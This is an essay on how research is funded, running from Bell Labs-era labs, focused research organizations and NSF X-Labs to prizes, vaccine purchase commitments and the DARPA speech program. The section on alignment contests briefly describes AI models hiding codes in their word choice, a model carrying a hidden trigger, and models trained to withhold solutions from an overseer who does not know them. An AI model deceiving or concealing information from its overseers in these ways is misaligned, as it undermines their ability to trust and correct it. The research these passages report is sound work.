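BBN started as an acoustics consultancy founded by MIT professors. In 1957 it hired the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who wanted people to be able to work with computers directly instead of handing in punch cards and waiting for the results. According to FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research organizations, the firm paid for this work by finding customers who needed part of it. For example, the National Institutes of Health funded an administrative computer system for Massachusetts General Hospital. BBN had no great interest in hospital records, but the contract supported years of work on computers that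 respond immediately.

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, decided to connect computers at different universities, but the machines came from different makers and could not communicate. The agency asked for a small computer, called an Interface Message Processor, to handle the messages at each site. BBN won the contract for the first four at the end of 1968. Frank Heart led its team of about a dozen people, several of whom had built fast-responding systems at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

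They adapted an existing Honeywell minicomputer instead of designing a new one, and put most of their effort into a compact program that broke each message into packets and checked them for errors. Each machine sent packets along whichever route seemed fastest at the time, and kept a copy of each packet until the next machine confirmed it had arrived. The first machine reached the University of California, Los Angeles, about eight months after work began, and all four sites had theirs by the end of 1969.

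BBN's engineering was excellent, but its problem was of a different kind from the one Shockley's group faced. Paul Baran at RAND and Donald Davies in Britain had already proposed sending data in packets, and ARPA's request described what the machines had to do, so the team could work to a deadline and test each part against a specification. It needed people who could design hardware and software together. University departments seldom kept such people on staff, and large contractors usually put hardware and software designers in separate divisions.

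FreakTakes calls for many more firms like BBN. It reports that a handful of them recently won more money in a year from ARIA, the British agency, than all the laboratories at the University of Cambridge combined. This is good evidence that such firms appeal to an ARPA-style funder, but weak evidence about their results, because ARIA had been funding research for less than two years. The newsletter's author is trying to raise $10 million for a fund to support such firms.

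### Hollingsworth's comparison of biomedical laboratories

Three famous laboratories are too few to show which of their features mattered. The historian and sociologist J. Rogers Hollingsworth, of the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues spent many years studying nearly 300 major discoveries in basic biomedical science made in Britain, France, Germany and the United States during the twentieth century. To avoid relying on his own taste, Hollingsworth counted a discovery as major if it had won one of several leading prizes, such as the Nobel Prize or the Royal Society's Copley Medal, or had come close to a Nobel through repeated nominations. The researchers used archives and hundreds of interviews to find out how the scientists' laboratories and institutions had been organized, and compared places that made several major discoveries with others that made few or none.

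The productive institutions tended to bring together several fields of science, and their scientists often talked across fields. Their leaders could see where different fields were heading and hired accordingly. Colleagues criticized each other's work rigorously but supportively, and the institutions were largely independent of outside control. Large institutions with many departments did worse, as did those with a lot of hierarchy and bureaucracy. Too much variety could also be a problem, if people's fields were so distant that they had nothing to discuss. The Rockefeller Institute in New York, which for decades was small and had no conventional academic departments, did especially well.

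Bell Labs and the LMB had similar features. The LMB isn't separate confirmation, since it was included in Hollingsworth's sample because of its prizes. Bell's semiconductor group is a better check because it worked in a different science and for a company.

The comparison with less successful places is the most valuable part of the study. Suppose that 2 percent of good laboratories make a major discovery, and that 90 percent of those have a certain set of features. If 90 percent of the other laboratories have them too, the features don't help a funder predict which laboratories will make a major discovery. If only 30 percent of the others have them, a laboratory with the features has about a 6 percent chance of a major discovery, compared with about 0.3 percent for one without them. A historian who studied only the successful laboratories couldn't tell these two cases apart, because 90 percent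 of those laboratories would have the features in both.

Even in the favorable case, 94 percent of laboratories with the right features never make a major discovery. Hollingsworth himself found many well-organized laboratories that never did. A funder who builds one should therefore expect it not to make a major discovery, and would need to support many to have a good chance of one success.

Some biases remain even when a study includes unsuccessful laboratories. Interviewers and former staff who know that a laboratory won a Nobel Prize may be quicker to call its director farsighted. Success also brings money, independence and talented applicants, so some features of successful laboratories may be results of a discovery rather than causes of it. And prize committees reward scientific discoveries by a few named people. They would probably overlook a team of 30 that built a database everyone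 else used, and they don't consider whether a laboratory reached a goal it had set in advance.

Other writers have drawn strong conclusions from successes alone. The blog *The Roots of Progress* cites Bell Labs and other famous laboratories to argue that funders should give block grants to organizations of hundreds of scientists. *The Discovery-Invention Cycle* (Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel, 2013) uses selected Nobel Prizes in physics to argue for long time horizons and for combining basic and applied work. Both recommendations may be right, but successes alone can't confirm them.

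### Focused research organizations

Some useful research products fit neither a university nor a company. A complete map of which approved drugs affect which proteins, for example, would need chemists, software engineers and managers working full time for years. A university laboratory relies heavily on students who need first-author papers, and adding measurements to a catalog won't earn them a doctorate. A company could hire the right people but would earn little from a map it gave away, and startup investors usually want their money back within about ten years.

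A focused research organization (FRO) is a team built to fill this kind of gap. Its founders name one tool, dataset or method and explain why nobody else will produce it. A funder then commits enough money for the whole job, and the founders hire perhaps 10 to 30 people to work on it together. The organization is supposed to release what it makes and then close, turn into a company or hand the work to someone else. Convergent Research, a nonprofit, has launched many existing FROs. The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022) gives the usual budget as $50 million over five years, while FreakTakes gives a range of $10 million to $100 million.

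| | Bell's semiconductor group | LMB | BBN's ARPANET team | FRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the problem | Scientists, in fields the company hires for | Scientists, within molecular biology | The customer | The founders, before funding |
| Source of money | Parent company | Block budget from a public funder | Contract | One large commitment, mostly from philanthropists |
| What counts as progress | New knowledge likely to help the company | Answers to important questions in biology | A working machine that meets the specification | A finished tool, dataset or method |
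| When the work ends | No fixed date | No fixed date | On delivery | After about five years |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) lists three early results from focused research organizations (FROs). EvE Bio has built the largest map of drug-target interactions so far. CWorthy has produced a global atlas of how well the ocean would absorb carbon dioxide if people made seawater more alkaline. The federation also reports that the Parallel Squared Technology Institute has cut the cost of proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins, 27-fold. Another FRO maintains Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematical proofs, though Microsoft researchers started it years earlier.

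The teams built what they had promised, which is an achievement. It is too early to know how much other scientists will discover with these products, or whether someone else would have made them a few years later. The Human Genome Project is an encouraging precedent, but tools also need maintenance after the teams that made them disband. The head of Cultivarium, an FRO that makes neglected microbes easier to study, is considering whether it could continue as a contractor in the style of BBN.

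Evidence that the form of organization matters comes mainly from the people who run these organizations. In *Experimenting with Science and Structure in Government*, Correa (2026) interviewed Seemay Chou, co-founder of the biology company Arcadia Science, which is another attempt to escape academic incentives, though not an FRO. Arcadia doesn't publish in journals and lists contributors alphabetically. According to Chou, every scientist there called the end of ranked authorship the biggest change, because they no longer had to protect their place on a paper before helping a colleague. That is plausible, but it comes from a founder describing staff who chose to join. Chou also said that for most such experiments of the past decade, there isn't enough information to know whether they fully succeeded. The Institute for Progress similarly wrote in 2022 that many of the new organizations were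 too young to have clear results.

The institute nevertheless listed cases where it thought privately run research had beaten government programs, including SpaceX against NASA's own rocket and Howard Hughes neuroscience against NIH grants. The two sides often had different goals, and the institute chose the pairs after the results were known. Choosing them beforehand would be a fairer test.

### Public programs that fund teams

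The US government has now adopted part of the idea. In August 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs", each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics. In December the NSF asked for comments on a similar plan, and in May 2026 it launched a program called X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years. A White House policy document, *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), has since told research agencies to support "a new generation of mission-driven research organizations".

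Selected teams first get up to $1.5 million for planning, and the best can then receive up to $50 million a year (ExecutiveGov). In an interview for *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), Adam Russell, who runs the program, described it as a way to bet on teams instead of projects. He wants a team to use the planning phase, which lasts about nine months, to bring the NSF "from disbelief to doubt" about the team's idea. A team can change its focus and staff as the work proceeds, but the NSF chooses the topics and pays for milestones. The first two topics were scientific instruments and components for quantum computers, and in September the NSF added three more, including AI for physical systems.

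The budget averages $150 million a year, enough for three laboratories at the maximum rate or 15 with the budget of a typical FRO. Watney's plan would have cost between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year. Even 15 laboratories would be far too few to show by their breakthroughs alone whether this model works better than ordinary grants. The NSF could learn more by tracking good applicants it rejected.

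The Federation of American Scientists, which supports X-Labs, reports that the economist Pierre Azoulay doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent laboratories. Some academics fear that X-Labs will take money from university research. The federation replies that the program uses only about 2 percent of the NSF's research budget and draws on a directorate that Congress created for such experiments. Others worry about accountability, because the teams will have a lot of independence while the administration seeks more political control over grants.

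### When nobody can specify the product

The most important objection to FROs is that they work best when the obstacle is mainly a lack of engineers and steady funding, because founders have to say what they will build before they get the money. If Bell had set up an FRO in 1945 to build Shockley's first amplifier, its main experiment would have missed the target by a factor of a thousand. A good manager might have let Bardeen and Brattain investigate why, but a manager who had promised a funder that device would have had a strong reason to keep adjusting it or to close the project.

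Some advocates accept this distinction. The Institute for Progress' *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* proposes one type of award for institutes doing basic science and another for focused nonprofits that build tools. The NSF's first topics are closer to the second type.

Even so, a focused team can help with a problem it couldn't solve itself. Bell's physicists needed the metallurgists' pure germanium, and growing better crystals was a task that someone could specify and check. Alignment researchers could likewise ask a focused team to build software for examining what happens inside a model, or to assemble a large collection of realistic test situations. They would find it harder to specify what counts as good evidence that a much more capable system is safe. For that question, a small group from several fields, with secure funding and permission to change its mind,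 seems more promising than a team with a five-year plan and a named product.

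## When do prizes and purchase commitments produce research?

A focused research organization receives its money before it has built anything, so its funder bears the loss if the team fails. The sponsor of a prize announces a goal and pays whoever achieves it. In an advance market commitment, donors or a government promise to buy a product at a stated price before companies have developed it or built the factories to make it. Economists call prizes and advance market commitments "pull funding", and grants and research contracts "push funding".

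*AI safety prizes* (OscarD 2026) recommends prizes for problems where nobody can predict who will succeed but judges can easily verify success. Alignment research meets the first condition, but verifying success is the main difficulty.

### Who pays for the failures

Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 20 percent chance of success. A funder who gives grants to four independent teams spends $4 million and has a 59 percent chance of at least one success. If the funder offers a prize instead and the same four teams enter, each has about a 15 percent chance of winning it, so the prize must be about $6.8 million for a team to break even on average. The funder has a 59 percent chance of paying the prize, so its expected cost is also $4 million.

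So the prize costs as much on average as the grants, but the sponsor pays nothing if everyone fails, and the losing teams each lose $1 million. A prize saves money only when teams have other reasons to enter, such as fame or a product they hope to sell. Teams also need money up front, and while a large company can risk $1 million on a 15 percent chance, a graduate student with a better idea usually can't. OscarD suggests combining prizes with grants, and paying for partial results that teams agree to share, because competitors otherwise keep their findings secret and repeat each other's work.

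The sponsor also has to write the winning condition before anyone knows the answer, because teams need to know what to aim for and to trust that the sponsor won't change the terms after they have spent their money.

### The Longitude Prize

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. A navigator can work this out by comparing local time with the time at a known place. The full prize required accuracy to within half a degree after a voyage to the West Indies. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a clock could be wrong by no more than two minutes at the end of the voyage. No clock of the time was that accurate on a rolling ship. Many astronomers expected to use the moon's position among the stars instead.

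Parliament left the method open, which let John Harrison, a carpenter turned clockmaker, compete with the astronomers. He couldn't have worked for decades on the hope of a prize alone. The Board of Longitude, which judged the contest, gave him a series of grants starting in 1737. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, his watch was off by about 39 seconds after nearly seven weeks, a third of the error allowed under the contest rules.

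The law also required a method to be "practicable and useful at sea". The board doubted that one watch met this requirement, since it had taken years to make and Harrison had kept its workings to himself. In 1765 Parliament changed the terms so that Harrison would get half the money for explaining the watch, and the other half only after other timekeepers of the same kind had proved accurate. Nevil Maskelyne, who had worked on the rival moon method, joined the board that year when he became Astronomer Royal, and Harrison thought him biased. Harrison received the first half in 1765, but the board never awarded him the full prize. Parliament paid him another £8,750 in 1773, after King George III took up his case.

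The board was right to care whether the timekeeper could be copied, because the navy needed hundreds of them. Another maker's copy later worked well on James Cook's second voyage. Parliament could have required copies from the start, but in 1714 it had little reason to think of this. Anyone could print a table of the moon's positions, so copying became an issue only when the best solution turned out to be an intricate machine.

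### The Grand Challenges and the Netflix Prize

DARPA, which had paid contractors to develop a self-driving vehicle in the 1980s, tried a prize in March 2004. It offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Of the 106 teams that applied, 15 qualified. Nobody won, and the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles.

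DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. 195 teams applied and 23 reached the final. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit, and Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours. All but one finalist went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004.

The prize condition worked well because it was close to what DARPA wanted and officials could check it with a stopwatch. Universities and sponsors covered much of the cost, and a second race let the teams use what they had learned in the first. OscarD credits the challenges with bringing diverse talent into the field, and Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the self-driving car project it began in 2009. But the desert course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, and no company offered the public rides in driverless cars until 15 years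 after the second race.

The ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve unfamiliar visual puzzles, also had a threshold that nobody reached at first. In 2024 nobody won the $600,000 offered to the first team to solve 85 percent of a private set of puzzles. The organizers then moved to a harder set, on which the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 percent (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In December 2026 four teams passed 85 percent, and the best reached 91.25 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). AI improved very quickly over those years for other reasons, so the scores don't show how much the prize contributed.

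A prize with a precise winning condition can still reward the wrong thing. In 2006 Netflix, which then mailed DVDs to its customers, offered $1 million for a program that predicted their film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own. It published about 100 million ratings for teams to learn from and held others back to score the entries. Netflix's program had a typical error of 0.95 stars by the contest's measure, and a winner had to reduce this to 0.86. The leading team improved on Netflix's program by 8.4 percent in the first year. It took almost two more years to gain the remaining 1.6 percentage points, and a merged team of seven people won in 2009 by blending hundreds of models.

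Netflix adopted two methods from the first year's leading entry but not the final system. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy hadn't seemed worth the work of deploying it. By then the company had also moved to streaming, where it could see what people watched, so predicting their film ratings mattered less. Netflix probably still got good value for its $1 million. But the teams spent much of their effort on gains that hardly mattered to the company, because winning the prize required a 10 percent improvement in accuracy.

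### Do prizes increase invention?

Famous prizes have the same survivorship problem as famous laboratories. *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) avoids it by studying the awards for farm technology that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave at its annual competitions from 1839 to 1939. The society chose the categories for some of the awards by a strict rotation, so their timing didn't depend on which technology was advancing. Otherwise, the society might have offered a prize for steam plows because they were already improving quickly, and the prize would have seemed to cause progress that was coming anyway.

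The prizes attracted many more competitors, and the quality of patents in the same technologies rose, especially under the rotation. Medals were particularly effective, which suggests that recognition, or the advertising it brought, mattered more than cash. Some of the gain came from inventors who changed direction. If a prize for seed drills attracts someone who would otherwise have improved plows, progress on drills replaces progress on plows. The working paper version of *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* concluded that such switching could not explain the increase, but the published article concluded that it explained part of it.

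*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, is less encouraging. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, and inventors with something valuable to sell typically took out a patent and ignored the prizes. This was a problem for the society because it wanted to encourage industry, but it would matter less to a funder who wants research that the market doesn't reward, which may include much alignment research.

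Neither study provides much evidence about very hard problems. Judges at a farm show could watch a machine work, and nobody doubted that better plows and drills were possible. The agricultural study is good evidence that prizes can attract inventors and improve what they produce, but not that prizes can solve problems nobody knows how to solve.

### Buying vaccines in advance

Drug companies have long been reluctant to invest in vaccines for poor countries because they doubt they will earn a good return (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*). They also face a bargaining problem called hold-up. Suppose a factory costs $300 million and each dose then costs $2 to make. The company will build only if it expects a price well above $2. Once the factory is built, selling at $2.10 is better than not selling, and a buyer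 who knows this can push the price down. A company that expects this won't build. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models advance market commitments as a solution, since they bind the buyer to terms before the company invests. Harrison had no such protection when Parliament rewrote the terms of his prize.

The first large purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. In 2010 the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The donors paid each company an extra $3.50 a dose until it had received $225 million, so each got $7 a dose for its first 64 million doses.

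The donors could write a precise condition because scientists already understood the product. For example, a vaccine had to cover the strains responsible for at least 60 percent of severe infections in the region. *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by Kremer, Levin and Snyder, reports that companies had developed three vaccines, more than 150 million children had received one, and the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

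However, GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already approved in rich countries, or close to it, when the donors signed the agreement in 2009. The commitment therefore paid mostly for factories and a reliable supply, not for discovery. Donors might also have saved many of the same lives by buying doses under ordinary contracts. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside assessment, recommended further robustness checks on the review's estimates. The economists' model implies that the best terms depend heavily on how far along the product is, so success with a nearly finished vaccine is weak evidence about a product that still needs a scientific breakthrough.

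### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government began Operation Warp Speed to get a COVID-19 vaccine quickly. It supported six candidates, two from each of three technologies, and paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which candidates would work. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) treat the program's purchase agreements as similar to advance market commitments and conclude that such commitments need other measures alongside them.

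The Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines show why a funder might want to pay for development as well as commit to buying the result. Pfizer could pay for its own trials, so the U.S. government only agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if regulators authorized the vaccine. Moderna had never brought a product to market. The government gave it about $1 billion for development, then ordered 100 million doses for another $1.5 billion. With only a purchase commitment, Moderna might not have been able to develop its vaccine, which became one of the two most successful.

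Regulators authorized both vaccines in December 2020, a third from Johnson & Johnson in February 2021, and Novavax's in 2022. The other two never received US authorization. The six candidates weren't fully independent, because all of them trained the immune system to recognize the same part of the virus, the spike protein. Earlier research on related viruses had suggested that this was likely to work. Regulators had announced in June 2020 that a vaccine should be at least 50 percent effective, which trials with tens of thousands of volunteers could test within months.

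### Two contests in alignment

In 2022 alignment researchers ran two contests that asked for very different things.

| | Eliciting latent knowledge | Inverse Scaling Prize |
|---|---|---|
| What people submitted | A method for training a model to report what it knows | Test questions on which larger language models do worse |
| Money offered | $5,000 to $50,000 per winning proposal | Up to $250,000 in total |
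| Entries | 197 | 99 |
| Awards | 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 of $1,000 | 11 prizes of $5,000 |
| Total paid | $274,000 | $55,000 |

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment, ran the contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In one example of the problem, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief puts a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the diamond still in place. The system may contain information that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the camera would think it was safe. Developers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the system's information, but training could instead produce one that predicts what a person would believe. Both give the same answers in every case that people can check, so rewarding correct answers doesn't favor either one.

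Nobody knew what a solution would look like, so the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set a more modest condition than solving the problem. The center's staff had listed situations in which known training methods would fail. A proposal could win $5,000 if it worked in all of them and the judges would need a new counterexample to defeat it. The top award of $50,000 was for a promising idea that the center hadn't considered, or one that could be defeated only with a new idea.

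One common proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI perform a task. The judges objected that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, which would help the second AI without making the answers true. They gave such proposals $1,000. Prizes went to proposals that blocked simple codes and so forced the judges to make a more pessimistic assumption about what a reporter could do.

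The Alignment Research Center reported that most entries explored approaches it had already considered. It also acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. When one entrant argued that the judges' counterexample didn't apply to his proposal, a member of the center replied that he might have misunderstood it. The only test of a proposal was whether a few experts could think of an objection, whereas Harrison's watch could be tested on a voyage to Barbados.

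Nobody solved the problem, though the center had said that a major purpose of the prize was to help people understand it well enough to contribute. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later proved that no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behavior can guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the system, which the center had told entrants it considered more promising.

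The Inverse Scaling Prize had a condition that was easier to check. Entrants had to submit tasks on which language models do worse as developers make them larger and train them on more text. Models usually improve with scale, and the organizers wanted exceptions that might reveal a flaw in the training. In one winning task, models had to complete a quotation that began "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead. The organizers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants could not tune tasks to those models, and paid people to confirm that the answers were right.

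The judges also reserved the larger awards for failures with serious consequences, and nobody won them. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inverse Scaling* that many tasks showed larger models performing worse but did not convincingly show real-world harm. Some of the failures proved temporary. Google's largest models reversed the trend on several winning tasks, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect on one that asked for simple algebra.

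Other researchers have nevertheless used the contest's results. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested the winning tasks on models that reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning did little harm on those tasks, so the researchers built new ones where it did harm. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) uses one of the explanations proposed by McKenzie and colleagues, that larger models are misled by plausible wrong answers, to help explain why some larger models do worse at questions about images. For $55,000, the contest produced useful results, though they are far from a method for making AI safe.

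### Paying for what judges can check

The two contests suggest that alignment prizes work better for finding failures than for finding solutions. One clear example can prove that a training method fails, but surviving every objection so far doesn't prove that a method works. A sponsor can also hide a known answer for contestants to find. OscarD describes a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hid a trigger in a model and asked people to find it. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke and Bhatnagar (2026) trained models to find software vulnerabilities but withhold the solutions when they think their overseer doesn't know them. A new ELK contest could score methods by how much of the withheld information they recover from such models. But a method that recovers planted secrets might miss ones that arise naturally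 in training.

The Alignment Research Center has moved toward problems with a computed score. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes its new contest for algorithms that estimate a neural network's average output from its internal numbers, using limited computation. Judges can find the right answer by running the network an enormous number of times. The center hopes that similar methods will eventually predict rare, dangerous behavior that ordinary testing would miss.

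Even this contest has weak points. Hilton and colleagues warn that people could cheat by tampering with the program that counts computation. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, promised in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* to rescore earlier entries if the measure of computation changed significantly. Rescoring keeps the scores comparable but can still hurt a team that planned around the old rules. The networks also have random internal numbers, whereas real AI systems get theirs from training. A winner could meet the condition exactly and still contribute little to alignment if the method doesn't work on trained systems.

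Purchase commitments need a buyer who can describe the product. OscarD thinks this is possible for some hardware, such as devices that would let a data center run AI models but not train new ones. A government could promise to buy a set number of these devices at a set price, as donors did with vaccines. It couldn't do the same for "an aligned AI system" without first deciding how to tell whether it had received one.

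A sponsor who rewards finished work doesn't have to write a condition for winning. Harms gave researchers $27,000 and then $48,000 for work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it (*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, 2026). Such prizes reward ideas nobody would have thought to ask for, but researchers can't count on the money when they choose a project. Harms acknowledges that the awards represent one person's judgment and hopes to make them large and regular enough for people to aim for.

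OscarD also considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees that alignment is solved. He doubts that a single prize at the end is best, because progress will probably come in many smaller steps. The panel would also have to judge whether alignment is solved, the question that makes alignment hard, while teams that stood to gain billions tried to persuade it. If the panel awarded the prize by mistake, AI companies might treat the award as proof that a dangerous system was safe to release.

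## Do fixed targets push research toward what is easy to demonstrate?

Netflix got the 10 percent improvement it had asked for and then didn't use it. An agency that pays for research in advance runs a similar risk when it sets a fixed target, meaning a measurable result that is chosen at the start and not revised as people learn more. The target stands in for something harder to measure, so researchers may reach it without achieving much of what the agency wanted.

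### Goodhart's law and the multitask model

This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In 1975 he observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control something. He was writing about the money supply, which seemed a good guide to the rest of the economy until governments began to set targets for it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

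Fixed targets don't always push research toward what is easy to demonstrate. ARPA-E's target of $100 per kilowatt-hour became a benchmark for the whole storage industry, and cheap storage is useful however a company achieves it. Funders need to know when a target will do harm and how much harm it will do.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a precise answer in 1991 with their multitask model. A worker spends t₁ hours on one task and t₂ hours on another, and the employer can measure output only on the first. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each hour's worth of measured output. The worker's personal cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total hours, because the two tasks are equally tiring. Most people are willing to do a reasonable amount of work for their salary, so this cost starts to rise only after, say, 40 hours.

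The worker chooses the hours that maximize αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂). With no bonus, the worker puts in 40 hours and will divide them however the employer asks. With any bonus at all, moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns the worker α without adding to the total hours worked, so the worker abandons the unmeasured task. If that task is essential, the employer does best to set α at zero and pay a plain salary. This central result of the model holds even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the worker doesn't mind risk.

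Real workers usually have some interest in both tasks, so a bonus draws away only part of their time. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × k,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured task gains. The bonus should be small, or even negative, when the tasks compete for time and the unmeasured one is valuable. If working on one task makes the other easier, k is negative, and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

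Suppose a researcher has 40 hours a week to divide between preparing a demonstration and understanding why the method works. The first hour on either task brings $100 worth of personal satisfaction, and each further hour on the same task brings $2.50 less. With no bonus, the researcher spends 20 hours on each. The funder needs both, so the value of the week's work is proportional to the product of the hours spent on each task.

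| Bonus per hour of demonstration work | Hours on the demonstration | Hours on understanding | Value to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $50 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

With a $50 bonus, the researcher does 50 percent more work on the demonstration, but the value of the week's work falls by a quarter. A funder who sees only demonstrations would think the bonus had worked.

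The example assumes that a researcher can improve the demonstration without understanding the method. If passing required understanding the method, the same bonus would pay for both the demonstration and the understanding. Whether a target distorts research therefore depends largely on whether a team can reach it without learning what the funder wanted to know. Two DARPA programs had targets precise enough to check this.

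### Speech understanding and the thousand-word target

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program. Computers could then recognize a few hundred words if the speaker paused between them. Roberts wanted a system that could follow continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had written a scathing letter to a journal about people who thought such systems were possible.

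Roberts's advisers, who included J.C.R. Licklider, proposed a vocabulary of 1,000 words instead. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow that with another five years. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon University, BBN, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the System Development Corporation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

The target had 19 parts. Petrick (1977), in *Report of the ACL 1977 Annual Meeting Panel on Speech Understanding*, lists them alongside the results of BBN's system, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"). Reddy, who headed Carnegie Mellon's speech group, reports the results of its best system, Harpy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. The table compares the two systems on the main points.

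| | Target for 1976 | Harpy | HWIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words | 1,097 words |
| Grammar | Could be "highly artificial" | About 10 possible next words | About 196 possible next words |
| Sentences with the wrong meaning | Under 10% | 5% | 57% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million | About 470 million |

Harpy comfortably exceeded the target, mostly because of the second row. Its designers combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the ways words run together into one large network in advance. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. Harpy compared the speaker's voice with many paths at once and kept only those that matched almost as well as the best, a technique now called beam search. Searching only permitted sentences made Harpy fast and accurate, but it couldn't recognize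 any others.

The number of possible sentences grows quickly with the number of words a grammar allows at each point. A grammar that allows about 10 allows roughly a million six-word sentences, while one that allows 196 allows about 57 trillion. Each team supplied its own figure, so the comparison is rough, but other evidence from Carnegie Mellon also suggests that the grammar mattered. Researchers there tested a second system, Hearsay-II, on two grammars with the same vocabulary. It got the meaning wrong 16 percent of the time with the simple grammar, which Harpy also used, and 26 percent of the time with a richer one. The share of sentences with any error rose from 16 to 42 percent.

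When someone at the 1977 panel asked why Carnegie Mellon had done so much better than the others, researchers from all three teams on stage gave similar answers. Carnegie Mellon had used a much more restrictive grammar and perhaps an easier subject, searching a collection of abstracts about AI. It "had no real theory" and added dictionary entries as needed. But it had also written more efficient programs and planned its time better. It could test ten sentences an hour, while BBN could test ten a night. BBN had aimed at a harder problem and was still improving by about 10 percent a month when time ran out.

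The target explicitly allowed an artificial grammar, so Carnegie Mellon broke no rules by using one. BBN's more natural grammar was closer to what Roberts had originally wanted, but it earned BBN no credit. It also hurt BBN's results, because every sentence the grammar added was another one the system could confuse with the right answer. The incentive was therefore even worse than in the multitask model, where unmeasured work only takes time away from measured work.

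Donald Walker of SRI told the panel that the emphasis on a working system had been good in some respects but had kept the teams from following many promising lines of research. William Woods of BBN also regretted that the teams had made too many decisions without enough experiments. But he thought more results along the way might have kept the sponsors interested, so he partly wanted more demonstrations.

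### The dispute over testing and the canceled follow-on

The program's planners had set a target score, but nobody had worked out in advance exactly how to test the systems. People at the agency and elsewhere disagreed about how the final tests had been run. Some researchers and some of the agency's own managers concluded that the program had failed, but Reddy thought its target was one of the few five-year predictions in AI research that had come true on time and within budget.

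The agency ended the program without funding the second five years. Licklider said later that the speech project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it hadn't produced an obviously impressive device. Another AI researcher, Mark Stefik, saw the project as a warning against setting short-term goals too early in an undeveloped field. Both comments appear in the National Research Council's history. By the 1977 meeting, nobody on the panel knew of a current government contract specifically for speech recognition, and Walker complained that the agency had brought groups together, educated them and then disbanded them.

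Licklider's remark suggests that funders can't count on a target to protect a program. The target was modest because his committee had thought Roberts's idea too ambitious. But the military had little use for a system that understood a thousand words in an artificial grammar and took many times longer to process a sentence than a person took to say it. The agency could accept that Harpy had met the target and still see little reason to continue the program.

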